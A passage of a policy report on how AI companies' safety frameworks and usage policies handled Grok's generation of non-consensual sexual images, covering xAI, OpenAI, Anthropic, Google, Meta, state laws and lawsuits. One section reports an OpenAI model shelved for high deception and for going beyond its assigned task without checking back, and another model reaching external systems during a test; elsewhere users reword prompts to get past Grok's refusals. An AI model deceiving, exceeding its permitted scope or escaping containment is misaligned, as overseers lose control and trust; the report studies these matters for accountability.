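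Management makes the final decision, and outsiders may advise or test but don't have a vote. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They found that a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes all final decisions and can do so without the group. In the version of Anthropic's framework they studied, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decisions.

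### Which risks the companies chose

OpenAI now has two frameworks, one voluntary and one legal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4. xAI's document has two versions, one from December (xAI, 2025) and one that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). Stelling and colleagues describe version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

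| Framework | Risk domains | NCII or harassment among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research and development | No |
| OpenAI, voluntary, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, legal, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No |
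| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, in Stelling and colleagues | Cyberattacks; CBRN; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might undermine human control | No |
| xAI, December 2025 | Malicious use, mainly CBRN and cyberattacks; loss of control | No |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No |

None of these six documents includes NCII or child sexual abuse material as a domain, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* understates the gap when it says that frameworks give NCII less emphasis.

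Companies seldom explain why they exclude a risk from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 gave more than a token account. OpenAI and Meta do publish tests for inclusion, under which a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Fabricated intimate images easily pass several of these. They are measurable, since outsiders have counted them, and irremediable, since a victim can't recall a picture once strangers have saved it. A company could argue that they aren't "net new", since people were making nude face-swaps in 2017, although Grok made them far easier to produce. But they fail OpenAI's severity test, because its voluntary framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold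 excludes most crimes against individuals before anyone considers how common they are.

Companies sometimes change these lists in response to the law. OpenAI removed mass manipulation and disinformation from its framework's critical risks in April 2025, in a revision that divided safety experts (Fortune, 2025). A year later, "harmful manipulation" was one of the four domains in its legal framework. The term comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI added the same domain in June 2026, citing the code in a footnote. If regulators had put NCII on the code's list of risks, the companies would probably have added it too. It is unclear how much that would achieve, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

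### xAI's framework of 30 December 2025

The December document is fairly specific about weapons. xAI lists steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should not help with, such as getting around export controls or acquiring dangerous pathogens. It also describes AI filters that scan conversations for these topics and block the answer. xAI names the tests it uses, including a set of questions on practical virology and 40 hacking challenges.

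It also sets two numerical limits for release. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states. The second limit is very loose, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass. None of the tests that xAI names, including these two, examines the images a model produces.

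Two passages come closer to covering what was happening on X. The first is what xAI calls its basic refusal policy, under which it trains and instructs its public models to refuse users who clearly intend to commit a crime that could seriously harm others. A request to undress a child in a photograph seems to qualify. A request to put a colleague in a bikini is harder to classify, because whether it is a crime depends on the country, and the user seldom states a criminal purpose. xAI set no test or limit for how often Grok had to refuse.

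In the second passage, on monitoring, xAI wrote that it watches the public's interactions with Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein". It presented Grok's presence on X as a form of transparency, because the public could comment on what the model did. Many people were doing so that week. By its own account, xAI was watching the feed where the abuse took place, but it had promised to respond only to the risks in its document. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same restriction in an earlier version, from August 2025.

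xAI also undertook to update the framework before it launched major new capabilities and in response to incidents. Musk had announced the button for editing other people's pictures less than a week before the date on the document, which doesn't mention image editing. A section headed "Operational and Societal Risks" might have been the natural place for it. That section deals with publishing information, outside reviews, theft of the model, the company's internal organisation and "truth-seeking" tools.

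xAI does use the word accountability there. It writes that it designates "risk owners" to foster it, meaning employees who are responsible for particular risks. In Bovens's terms these people could be part of the actor, but the document provides no forum. Employees may report breaches of the framework anonymously, and xAI "may" show unredacted material to outside testers or government agencies. The people in the photographs have no role.

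### The version of June 2026

The next dated version of xAI's safety framework took effect on 30 June 2026, after governments had opened investigations and xAI had promised to stop Grok from undressing real people on X. That version still included nothing on sexual images, harassment or child sexual abuse material.

The document changed a good deal in other respects. xAI removed both numerical limits and now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". It refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them. Nobody outside the company can check a model against an unpublished tier, whereas an outsider with access to the questions could have tested Grok against the old limit of one in 20. Manipulation is the only one of the four domains without its own section.

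xAI's framework has also improved. The company commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to giving the authorities incident reports where the law requires them. It says only that it "may" run extra tests on certain occasions, including after a serious incident or when a new integration into its own systems materially increases risk. The latter describes the December edit button quite well. xAI now also uses feedback from third parties to notice incidents. These could include a woman whose picture a stranger had altered, but the document doesn't give her a right to an answer.

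xAI has also left itself room to add the subject later. It notes that harms may affect "fundamental rights", reserves the option of assessing risks outside its four domains, and includes past incidents and effects on vulnerable groups in the information it collects. A company that wanted to bring NCII into its framework could do so under this wording without changing a line. Nothing in the wording requires it.

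### How firm are the promises?

Whether the frameworks cover a harm matters less if they commit companies to very little. To measure how strong the commitments are, Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving lower scores for wording like "we may consider" than for "we will".

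Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second, at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. On treating risks, which includes safeguards, xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve companies. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to impossible standards.

Much of the problem is that the frameworks leave companies discretion over what they do. Most of the companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" when they describe serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues tracked xAI's wording across versions of its framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of certain threats. By August, it had removed the commitment to outside testing and said only that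 it "may" notify law enforcement, wording that it kept in December. It is difficult for anyone to hold a company to a promise that it may do something, because such a promise is difficult to break.

The scores are limited as evidence because they measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document scores lower than a careless one with a good document. The paper gives xAI as an example of the latter, because it released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had undertaken to share test results. Scoring also involves judgement, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

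The study has a more basic limitation for NCII, which is not among the four domains it suggests to companies: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. A framework could therefore score very well without mentioning intimate images. Some of the findings are still relevant, particularly that nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for risks outside their existing categories. Looking for such risks might lead a company to add a neglected harm to its framework, though NCII was already a known risk by 2025.

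### When a framework becomes a legal duty

American states have begun to require safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which partly addresses the complaint that companies quietly reword their frameworks.

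A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and victims wouldn't receive the money.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

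These laws supply much of what voluntary frameworks lack. A public official can demand compliance, companies face penalties for breaches, and in Illinois an outside auditor will eventually check whether they comply. But the company still writes most of the rules by which the official or auditor will judge it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws, and the laws also adopted their focus on catastrophic risk.

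Some companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in other documents. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the legal minimum and its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. xAI uses a single document for both. Separating the promises makes some sense, since the laws use their own definitions, but it also means that a state may not be able to enforce the more ambitious ones.

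### Would SB 53 have applied to Grok?

SB 53's central term is "catastrophic risk", and xAI quotes the full definition in a footnote to its December framework. The table breaks the definition into phrases. A risk must meet every element in the first group, except that either the injuries or the property damage is enough. It must also involve at least one of the three kinds of conduct listed at the end.

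| Element of the definition | The Grok case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is foreseeable and material | People had misused image tools in this way for years, and Grok in particular for months | Yes, for this kind of harm |
| It comes from a frontier developer's work with a frontier model | xAI accepts that the law covers it, but the part of Grok that draws pictures may not be a frontier model | Probably |
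| The model will materially contribute to the harm | Grok made the images and posted them | Yes |
| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury | There were far more than 50 victims, but the known injuries are mainly psychological | Doubtful |
| *Or* property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion | Nobody has shown losses of this kind | No |
| The harm arises from a single incident | Many users made separate requests over many days | Doubtful |
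| (A) The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | It made pictures | No |
| (B) *Or* it acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Making a sexualised image is none of these | No |
| (C) *Or* it evades the control of its developer or user | It did what users asked | No |

Some of the doubtful answers could go the other way. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the image generator is too small to count, a lawyer could argue that the law covers the much larger chatbot that receives the request. Victims of fabricated images have described anxiety and depression, and a sympathetic court might call that serious injury. The court might also treat the launch of the edit button as one incident.

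None of this would be enough, because the case still doesn't fit any of the three kinds of conduct. (B) comes closest. Grok published its replies without anyone at xAI checking them first, so one could argue that there was no meaningful oversight, although a user had requested each picture. But (B)'s short list of crimes doesn't include sexual offences. If a user threatens to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays, it is the user who commits extortion, not the model. (C) covers almost the opposite problem, a model that doesn't do as it's told, whereas Grok complied with users' requests too readily.

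The images would fall outside the definition however many Grok made. So SB 53 didn't require xAI to test for this harm, plan safeguards against it, or report the January images within 15 days, as xAI must when a catastrophic risk comes true.

SB 53 could still cover this harm indirectly, because it penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. xAI's framework expressly goes beyond catastrophic risk, and its basic refusal policy covers criminal requests that risk severe harm. California's attorney general could argue that xAI broke this policy each time Grok sexualised a picture of a child after 1 January. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because xAI promised only to train and instruct its models to refuse, not that they would refuse, and a court may well decide that the law applies only to the parts of a framework that deal with catastrophic risk. If the argument did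 succeed, it would give other companies a reason to keep such promises out of their frameworks.

### Is it somebody else's job?

The companies can reasonably reply that they did not design these frameworks for everyday abuse. Anthropic writes that it also considers risks other than catastrophic ones important, that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns, and that it wants to keep the framework focused. A framework that covered every misuse of a chatbot would be very long, and it might divert the people responsible for preventing a biological attack to less serious problems such as spam.

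The two kinds of risk also call for different methods. A company has to test before release whether a model could help someone engineer a pandemic, because improving its filters after the first one would be too late. With abusive images, it can monitor use and correct the product within hours, if it is prepared to accept some victims. Capability thresholds also suit these images poorly, because even quite modest models can undress a person in a photograph. OpenAI similarly argues that companies can best address manipulation by monitoring products in use. These are reasons to handle NCII outside the framework.

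It doesn't justify handling image abuse with less authority. A framework has force because it connects a test to a decision about release. If the team responsible for image abuse can't delay a launch, it has to deal with the consequences of other people's decisions. The reply that another team handles this harm works only if that team is big enough for the job and somebody listens to it. Former employees' accounts of xAI cast doubt on both.

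The argument from method is also weaker for image editing than for manipulation, because testing before release would have been easy. In Reuters' mid-January test, Grok produced sexualised or humiliating pictures in 45 of 55 attempts. xAI's limit for restricted biology and chemistry questions at the time was one in 20, and Grok's rate would have been about 16 times that limit had it applied to requests of this kind. The comparison is rough, since the reporters chose their own requests and xAI's questions are secret, but the result is so far over the limit that a precise measurement isn't needed. A few employees could probably have found the problem in an afternoon in December.

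### When internal rules have held

There is good evidence from 2026 that frameworks and internal standards can stop a company from doing something profitable.

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a finished product in a very competitive market because of its own tests, and no regulator had ordered it to. The loss was real but limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

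OpenAI had taken on other burdens in August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they stop the process. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

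Anthropic's example is more ambiguous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is a bigger step than shelving one model, and the pause on releases concerned misuse by customers, which is closer to the Grok case. But probably no rule required Anthropic to take this step. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, but it removed the unilateral version of that promise in February 2026.

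Anthropic gave a serious reason for the change. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes some of its plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, with regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviewers. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened their own frameworks. Still, Anthropic paused in November at its own discretion, and if it had gone ahead with its releases, nobody could have invoked the old promise against it.

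The same is largely true of OpenAI. The company itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and could have lowered it. Enforcement also depends on the company's own staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). People outside the company have little means of checking who is right, though they could see that the model stayed unreleased.

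## What do usage policies promise, and who enforces them?

Anthropic defends leaving everyday abuse out of its safety framework partly by pointing to its usage policy, and its competitors could make the same argument. All the large developers have rules that cover sexual images of real people in some way. But these rules mainly bind the customer, and the company usually says only that it may act against the account of someone who breaks them.

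### What the rules prohibit

xAI has rewritten its rules considerably. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which dates from January of that year, contained a general ban on violating people's privacy as well as those on pornographic depictions and sexualising children, but it did not mention undressing anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke the ban on sexualising children. A picture of an adult colleague in a bikini was a harder case, because few people would call it pornographic.

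xAI has since closed this gap. In SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which it issued under its new name in August, it forbids undressing real people or altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, first recorded this clause on 12 July 2026. xAI may have added it earlier, so the date doesn't show how quickly the company reacted.

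The table compares xAI's current rules with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers people who use its Llama 3 model, while a separate set of Meta rules, which includes *Adult Sexual Exploitation*, covers what people post on Facebook and Instagram.

| Rules | Sexual images of real adults | Impersonation | Harassment |
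|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2026 | No undressing, no intimate or sexual alterations, no pornographic likenesses | Banned if deceptive | Bans stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details), but doesn't name harassment |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No non-consensual intimate content | Banned; no use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse people about what is authentic | Banned, with threats, intimidation and defamation |
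| Google, December 2024 | No NCII, no sexually explicit content | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Banned, with bullying and insults |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No NCII, no threats to share it, no tools for making it, no sexually explicit content | Banned if misleading; disclosed parody allowed | Banned, with bullying and humiliation |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Bans sexual violence and exploitation, but doesn't name intimate images | Banned without consent or legal right | Banned, with threats and bullying |
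| Meta, Facebook and Instagram | No NCII, if there is a sign that the person didn't consent; no promotion of nudification apps | Separate rule, mainly about fake accounts | Separate rule, which includes some sexualised fakes |

The differences in wording matter most for pictures that aren't explicit. Google's impersonation ban applies only when someone intends to deceive, and OpenAI's rule on likenesses applies only when the result could cause confusion. An openly labelled fake of a Muslim woman without her hijab might break neither rule, so either company would have to rely on its harassment rule to stop it. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy allows these exceptions even for NCII, though it is hard to imagine Google making one there.

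Consent is difficult to check because a model can't determine it from a photograph and none of these companies' rules requires the user to prove it. Anthropic and Google avoid much of the problem by banning sexually explicit content regardless of consent. xAI allows some adult content, so it has to distinguish an invented or consenting adult from a stranger whose picture the user found online. That rule is much harder to enforce, and xAI added to the difficulty by choosing to offer "spicy mode".

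### How enforcement works

Enforcement begins in training, when the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests so that it learns to refuse similar ones. Separate filters, often smaller AI models, can then check each prompt before the generator runs and each picture before the user sees it. Checking the picture is especially useful against misleading prompts, because the check doesn't depend on what the user claimed to want. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean they broke the policy.

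If a company thinks a customer broke the policy, it can act against the account. Anthropic may warn the customer, limit access, or suspend or close the account. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a combination of automated and human review. Google notifies the customer of a confirmed violation, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on its AI products or on the customer's whole Google account, which may hold years of email. Google and OpenAI both let customers appeal a loss of access, but a woman whose picture a customer altered can't use that process to challenge a decision to leave the customer's account open.

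Child sexual abuse material is treated differently because the law requires American providers to report apparent cases they know of, though not to search for them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. xAI and OpenAI both name NCMEC in their policies, and Anthropic promises to report to the "relevant authorities". Reporting this material is the only step in the process that regularly involves anyone outside the company.

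The written rules are a poor guide to what a model will do. Google banned non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) by name in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update neither introduced new policies nor changed its enforcement. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. IBTimes UK describes a later WIRED test in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the prompts, while Gemini gave mixed results. Gemini had refused every request in Reuters' January test, so whether a model complies seems to depend on the request and the date as well as the company.

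Companies also have internal rules for their models' answers, which the public rarely sees. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's rules. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the rules permitted topless images of female public figures if a fish the woman was holding covered her breasts, so someone at Meta had evidently considered this kind of request. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a Meta spokesman who said the company had removed erroneous examples about children and acknowledged that its enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the updated document.

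### What the enforcement figures leave out

Most figures that AI companies publish count the companies' own actions. OpenAI, for example, sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, roughly 80 times as many as in the same months of 2024. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, new features for uploading pictures, or better detection. The reports also cover both material that users uploaded and material they tried to generate, so the total doesn't show how often OpenAI's safeguards failed.

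To judge enforcement, an outsider would want to know the share of abuse that the company misses:

share missed = abuse missed / (abuse caught + abuse missed)

The figures companies publish roughly measure how much abuse they catch. A company that catches 10,000 abusive requests would publish the same number whether it missed 1,000 (about 9% of the total) or 90,000 (90%). An increase in that number is also ambiguous, because it may come from better filters or from more abuse.

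Counting reports can also hide the scale of a single case. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) covers a suit in which the plaintiffs allege that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter and that xAI reported only one prompt. If they are right, the case would add a single report to xAI's total. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a class action accuse the company of not giving the authorities enough information about an alleged perpetrator. These allegations are untested, but NCMEC can't follow up on what a company leaves out of a report.

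An AI company can estimate how much abuse it misses by having people check a random sample of everything its model produced, including what its filters let through. Meta already does something similar for posts. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the amount of adult nudity Meta acted on and an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the nudity rule. But Meta states that these figures exclude its separate policy on sexual exploitation, which contains the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). AI companies have the prompts and outputs needed for such a sample, although checking private conversations raises privacy problems that checking public posts does not.

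### What the person in the picture can do

Some companies accept complaints from people who aren't customers. Google accepts them from anyone whose likeness another user generated or altered without consent in images or videos made with the Gemini app. Google may act against the user in response, but the person has to use a different form to request the picture's removal. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (May 2026) describes a notice-and-removal process that covers both real and generated images. A victim can use this process only if she knows that the picture exists, and many pictures circulate in private.

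An Instagram case shows how much enforcement can depend on the victim reporting the image herself. In September 2025 a user posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in some frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day, but nobody reviewed it. Two users then reported the video, and one of them appealed, but nobody reviewed the appeal either. The user who appealed said the woman was a friend who had not consented and had already closed her account.

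The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions about content. Meta's experts first reviewed the video after this appeal, and they decided to leave it up for adults. Meta's rule on NCII has three conditions: the image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, the person is nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and there is a sign that the person didn't consent. Meta argued that it had no indication that the woman in the video was a real person, since she hadn't reported it, but accepted that the video would have broken the rule if she had. The Board disagreed with Meta's decision. It found in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* that the video met all three conditions, and it ordered Meta to remove it.

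Meta has reason to be cautious about reports from third parties, because it can't easily verify that they speak for the person in the picture, and consenting adults might lose legitimate posts. The Board responded that sexualised AI impersonation of a real person is non-consensual by default. It recommended treating such impersonation as a sign that consent is missing and letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report on their behalf.

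This is one of the better examples of accountability under a company's own rules. An outsider complained, Meta had to answer questions, and a separate body overruled it and had the image removed. But the process took months to resolve a dispute over eight seconds of video, and the Board can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes. xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no comparable body for complaints about what their models generate.

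### Suing the user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that xAI accuses him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

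xAI argues that Harwood misused the product deliberately. In its 12-page complaint, it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says he "designed misleading prompts", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). It says that he turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, adds that he allegedly used two accounts and that Grok refused some of his prompts. If a court accepts this, Harwood can hardly say that he didn't know the images were forbidden. A person who keeps rewording a request after a refusal deserves most of the blame for what he eventually gets.

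The opposing argument is that xAI's design made such misuse easy. Tech Brew points to "spicy mode". In a separate case covered by Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), two state attorneys general allege that the mode's purpose was to produce nudity. During the flood on X, users had needed only to make plain requests.

The plaintiffs in a class action described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. They also allege that Grok couldn't have made the deepfakes if xAI had used them. This second claim is probably too strong, because Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered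 the data. Filtering makes abuse harder, but developers still need other safeguards.

Harwood may have worked hard to get around Grok's safeguards, and those safeguards may also have been inadequate. But xAI's lawsuit is only about whether he broke his contract with the company, so a ruling against him wouldn't settle whether xAI had taken reasonable care. The children aren't parties to that contract, and any damages would go to xAI. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) ridicules the company for bringing the case while it faces lawsuits over the same problem.

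xAI and X also put the emphasis on users outside court. When NBC reported in April that people were still making such images, X replied, as IBTimes UK recounts, that it prohibits users from "using our tools to undress real people". In a version of xAI's privacy policy from October that ConductAtlas recorded, the company warns that its service may include sexual situations depending on "which modes the user purposely selects". Both statements are reasonable as far as they go, but the company decides which modes exist and what they will do.

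The law gives some support for concentrating on users. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that people shown in Grok's images may already be able to sue for invasion of privacy, defamation or emotional distress. It expects such claims to apply to users who make, share or sell the images and, in limited cases, to developers. A claim against a user helps a victim only if she can identify the user, who may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money.

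The terms can also work against victims who have accounts. KQED reports that when people sued xAI over Grok's images, including fake nudes, the company invoked a clause requiring disputes to go to Texas. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI hasn't shown that their clients agreed to it. One plaintiff opened his account in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to future changes.

### When testing would be a crime

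Developers usually test their safeguards by having staff or hired testers ask the model for forbidden material in many different ways and counting how often they get it. With sexual images of children, each successful attempt could be a crime. US federal law bans producing and possessing such images, with no exception for research. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them may have a defence against a charge of possession, but not against a charge of producing them.

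Developers can partly work around this. They can remove known abuse images from the training data, test the prompt filter with the image generator switched off, and check separately whether the model can draw nude adults and clothed children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. But none of this measures how often the finished product will make the illegal image when someone asks for it.

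Outside testers have the same problem, since nobody could lawfully repeat Reuters' test of Grok with a child's photograph. Most of the evidence about children therefore comes from images that abusers had already made. Companies' terms also restrict testing, even with photographs of adults. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and xAI allows people to circumvent its safeguards only if they belong to an official testing team or have its written consent. These rules help companies close the accounts of people who are caught misusing a product and then claim to be researchers, but they also let a company decide who may check its product.

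In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to address the legal problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. Such testing needs strict safeguards, because too broad an exemption would give offenders an excuse. The proposal did not require testing, so a developer could still choose not to find out what its model can produce.

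This obstacle only partly explains what happened with Grok, because xAI could lawfully have tested the edit button on photographs of consenting adults. A filter that reliably stopped Grok from undressing anyone in a photograph would have protected children too.

### How OpenAI changed its rules for Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora is a useful comparison because complaints there led to changes within weeks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* banned NCII for users of both ChatGPT and Sora. But ChatGPT's image generator could depict public figures, who had to fill in a form if they objected. For the new Sora app, launched that September, OpenAI asked living people to opt in by recording a short video and then choosing who could use their likeness.

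This protection didn't cover the dead, and users soon made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could also ask it not to use those figures' likenesses. The opt-in system didn't always protect living people either. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had generated his face and voice without his consent, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards.

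By March 2026, OpenAI was describing a much fuller set of controls, which covered the use of likenesses, protections for teenagers, filters for harmful content and tools for reporting it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI also said that every Sora video carried visible and invisible signs of its origin. These signs help viewers recognise a fake, but they do little for someone who objects to the fake being made at all.

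OpenAI did better than xAI here, mainly because it had built consent into the product before launch as well as writing it into the rules. It also responded quickly. But the people who obtained changes were a famous family and a well-known actor backed by a union. An office worker who finds herself in a stranger's video has much less influence over OpenAI and probably has to rely on the reporting button.

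### Where usage policies stop

These enforcement methods all depend on the company running the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run it. The developer then doesn't see the prompts or control the filters, and it has no user accounts to close. Meta's policy for Llama 3 still binds people who download the model, but Meta would usually have to learn about abuse from somebody else, and it asks the public to report violations by email.

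Users can also retrain an open-weight model for a purpose its developer prohibits. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of modified versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open-weight image generators, designed to produce non-consensual intimate images (NCII), mostly of women. People are now doing the same with video models. Someone who wants such images can use a version of Stable Diffusion that another user has already published without its filters, instead of having to trick them.

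The makers of nudification apps can't be expected to prevent this harm through their own usage policies, because undressing people in pictures is what they sell. Ding and colleagues describe a multi-million-dollar business in which customers can choose a sexual position for the person in the picture. The policies that matter are those of the companies the apps rely on, such as app stores, advertising networks and payment processors. Anthropic's ban on making tools for NCII is also a useful precaution, because someone could use a coding assistant to build one of these apps without asking it for pictures.

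Some of these surrounding companies have enforced their rules. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit against the business behind CrushAI, a nudification app. It also announced new technology for detecting ads for such apps and a plan to share information about them with other companies. This is a more convincing use of a company's terms than xAI's suit, because Meta hadn't made the tool and was suing a business built around the abuse. But the app's maker could still look for customers elsewhere.

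Ding and colleagues give an early example of how this happens. In February 2018 Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and tightened its rules on involuntary pornography. Many of the members moved to MrDeepFakes, where they could share videos and get technical help. DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, had a page on the code-sharing platform GitHub that linked to the site as a place to get support.

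## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

When one company bans an abuse, the people doing it can move to another that allows it, as Reddit's deepfake users did. A joint pledge might prevent some of this, because several companies make the same promise. Between July 2023 and September 2024, AI companies made four joint pledges that relate at least somewhat to fabricated sexual images. xAI signed only one, which was mainly about other risks.

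### Who promised what

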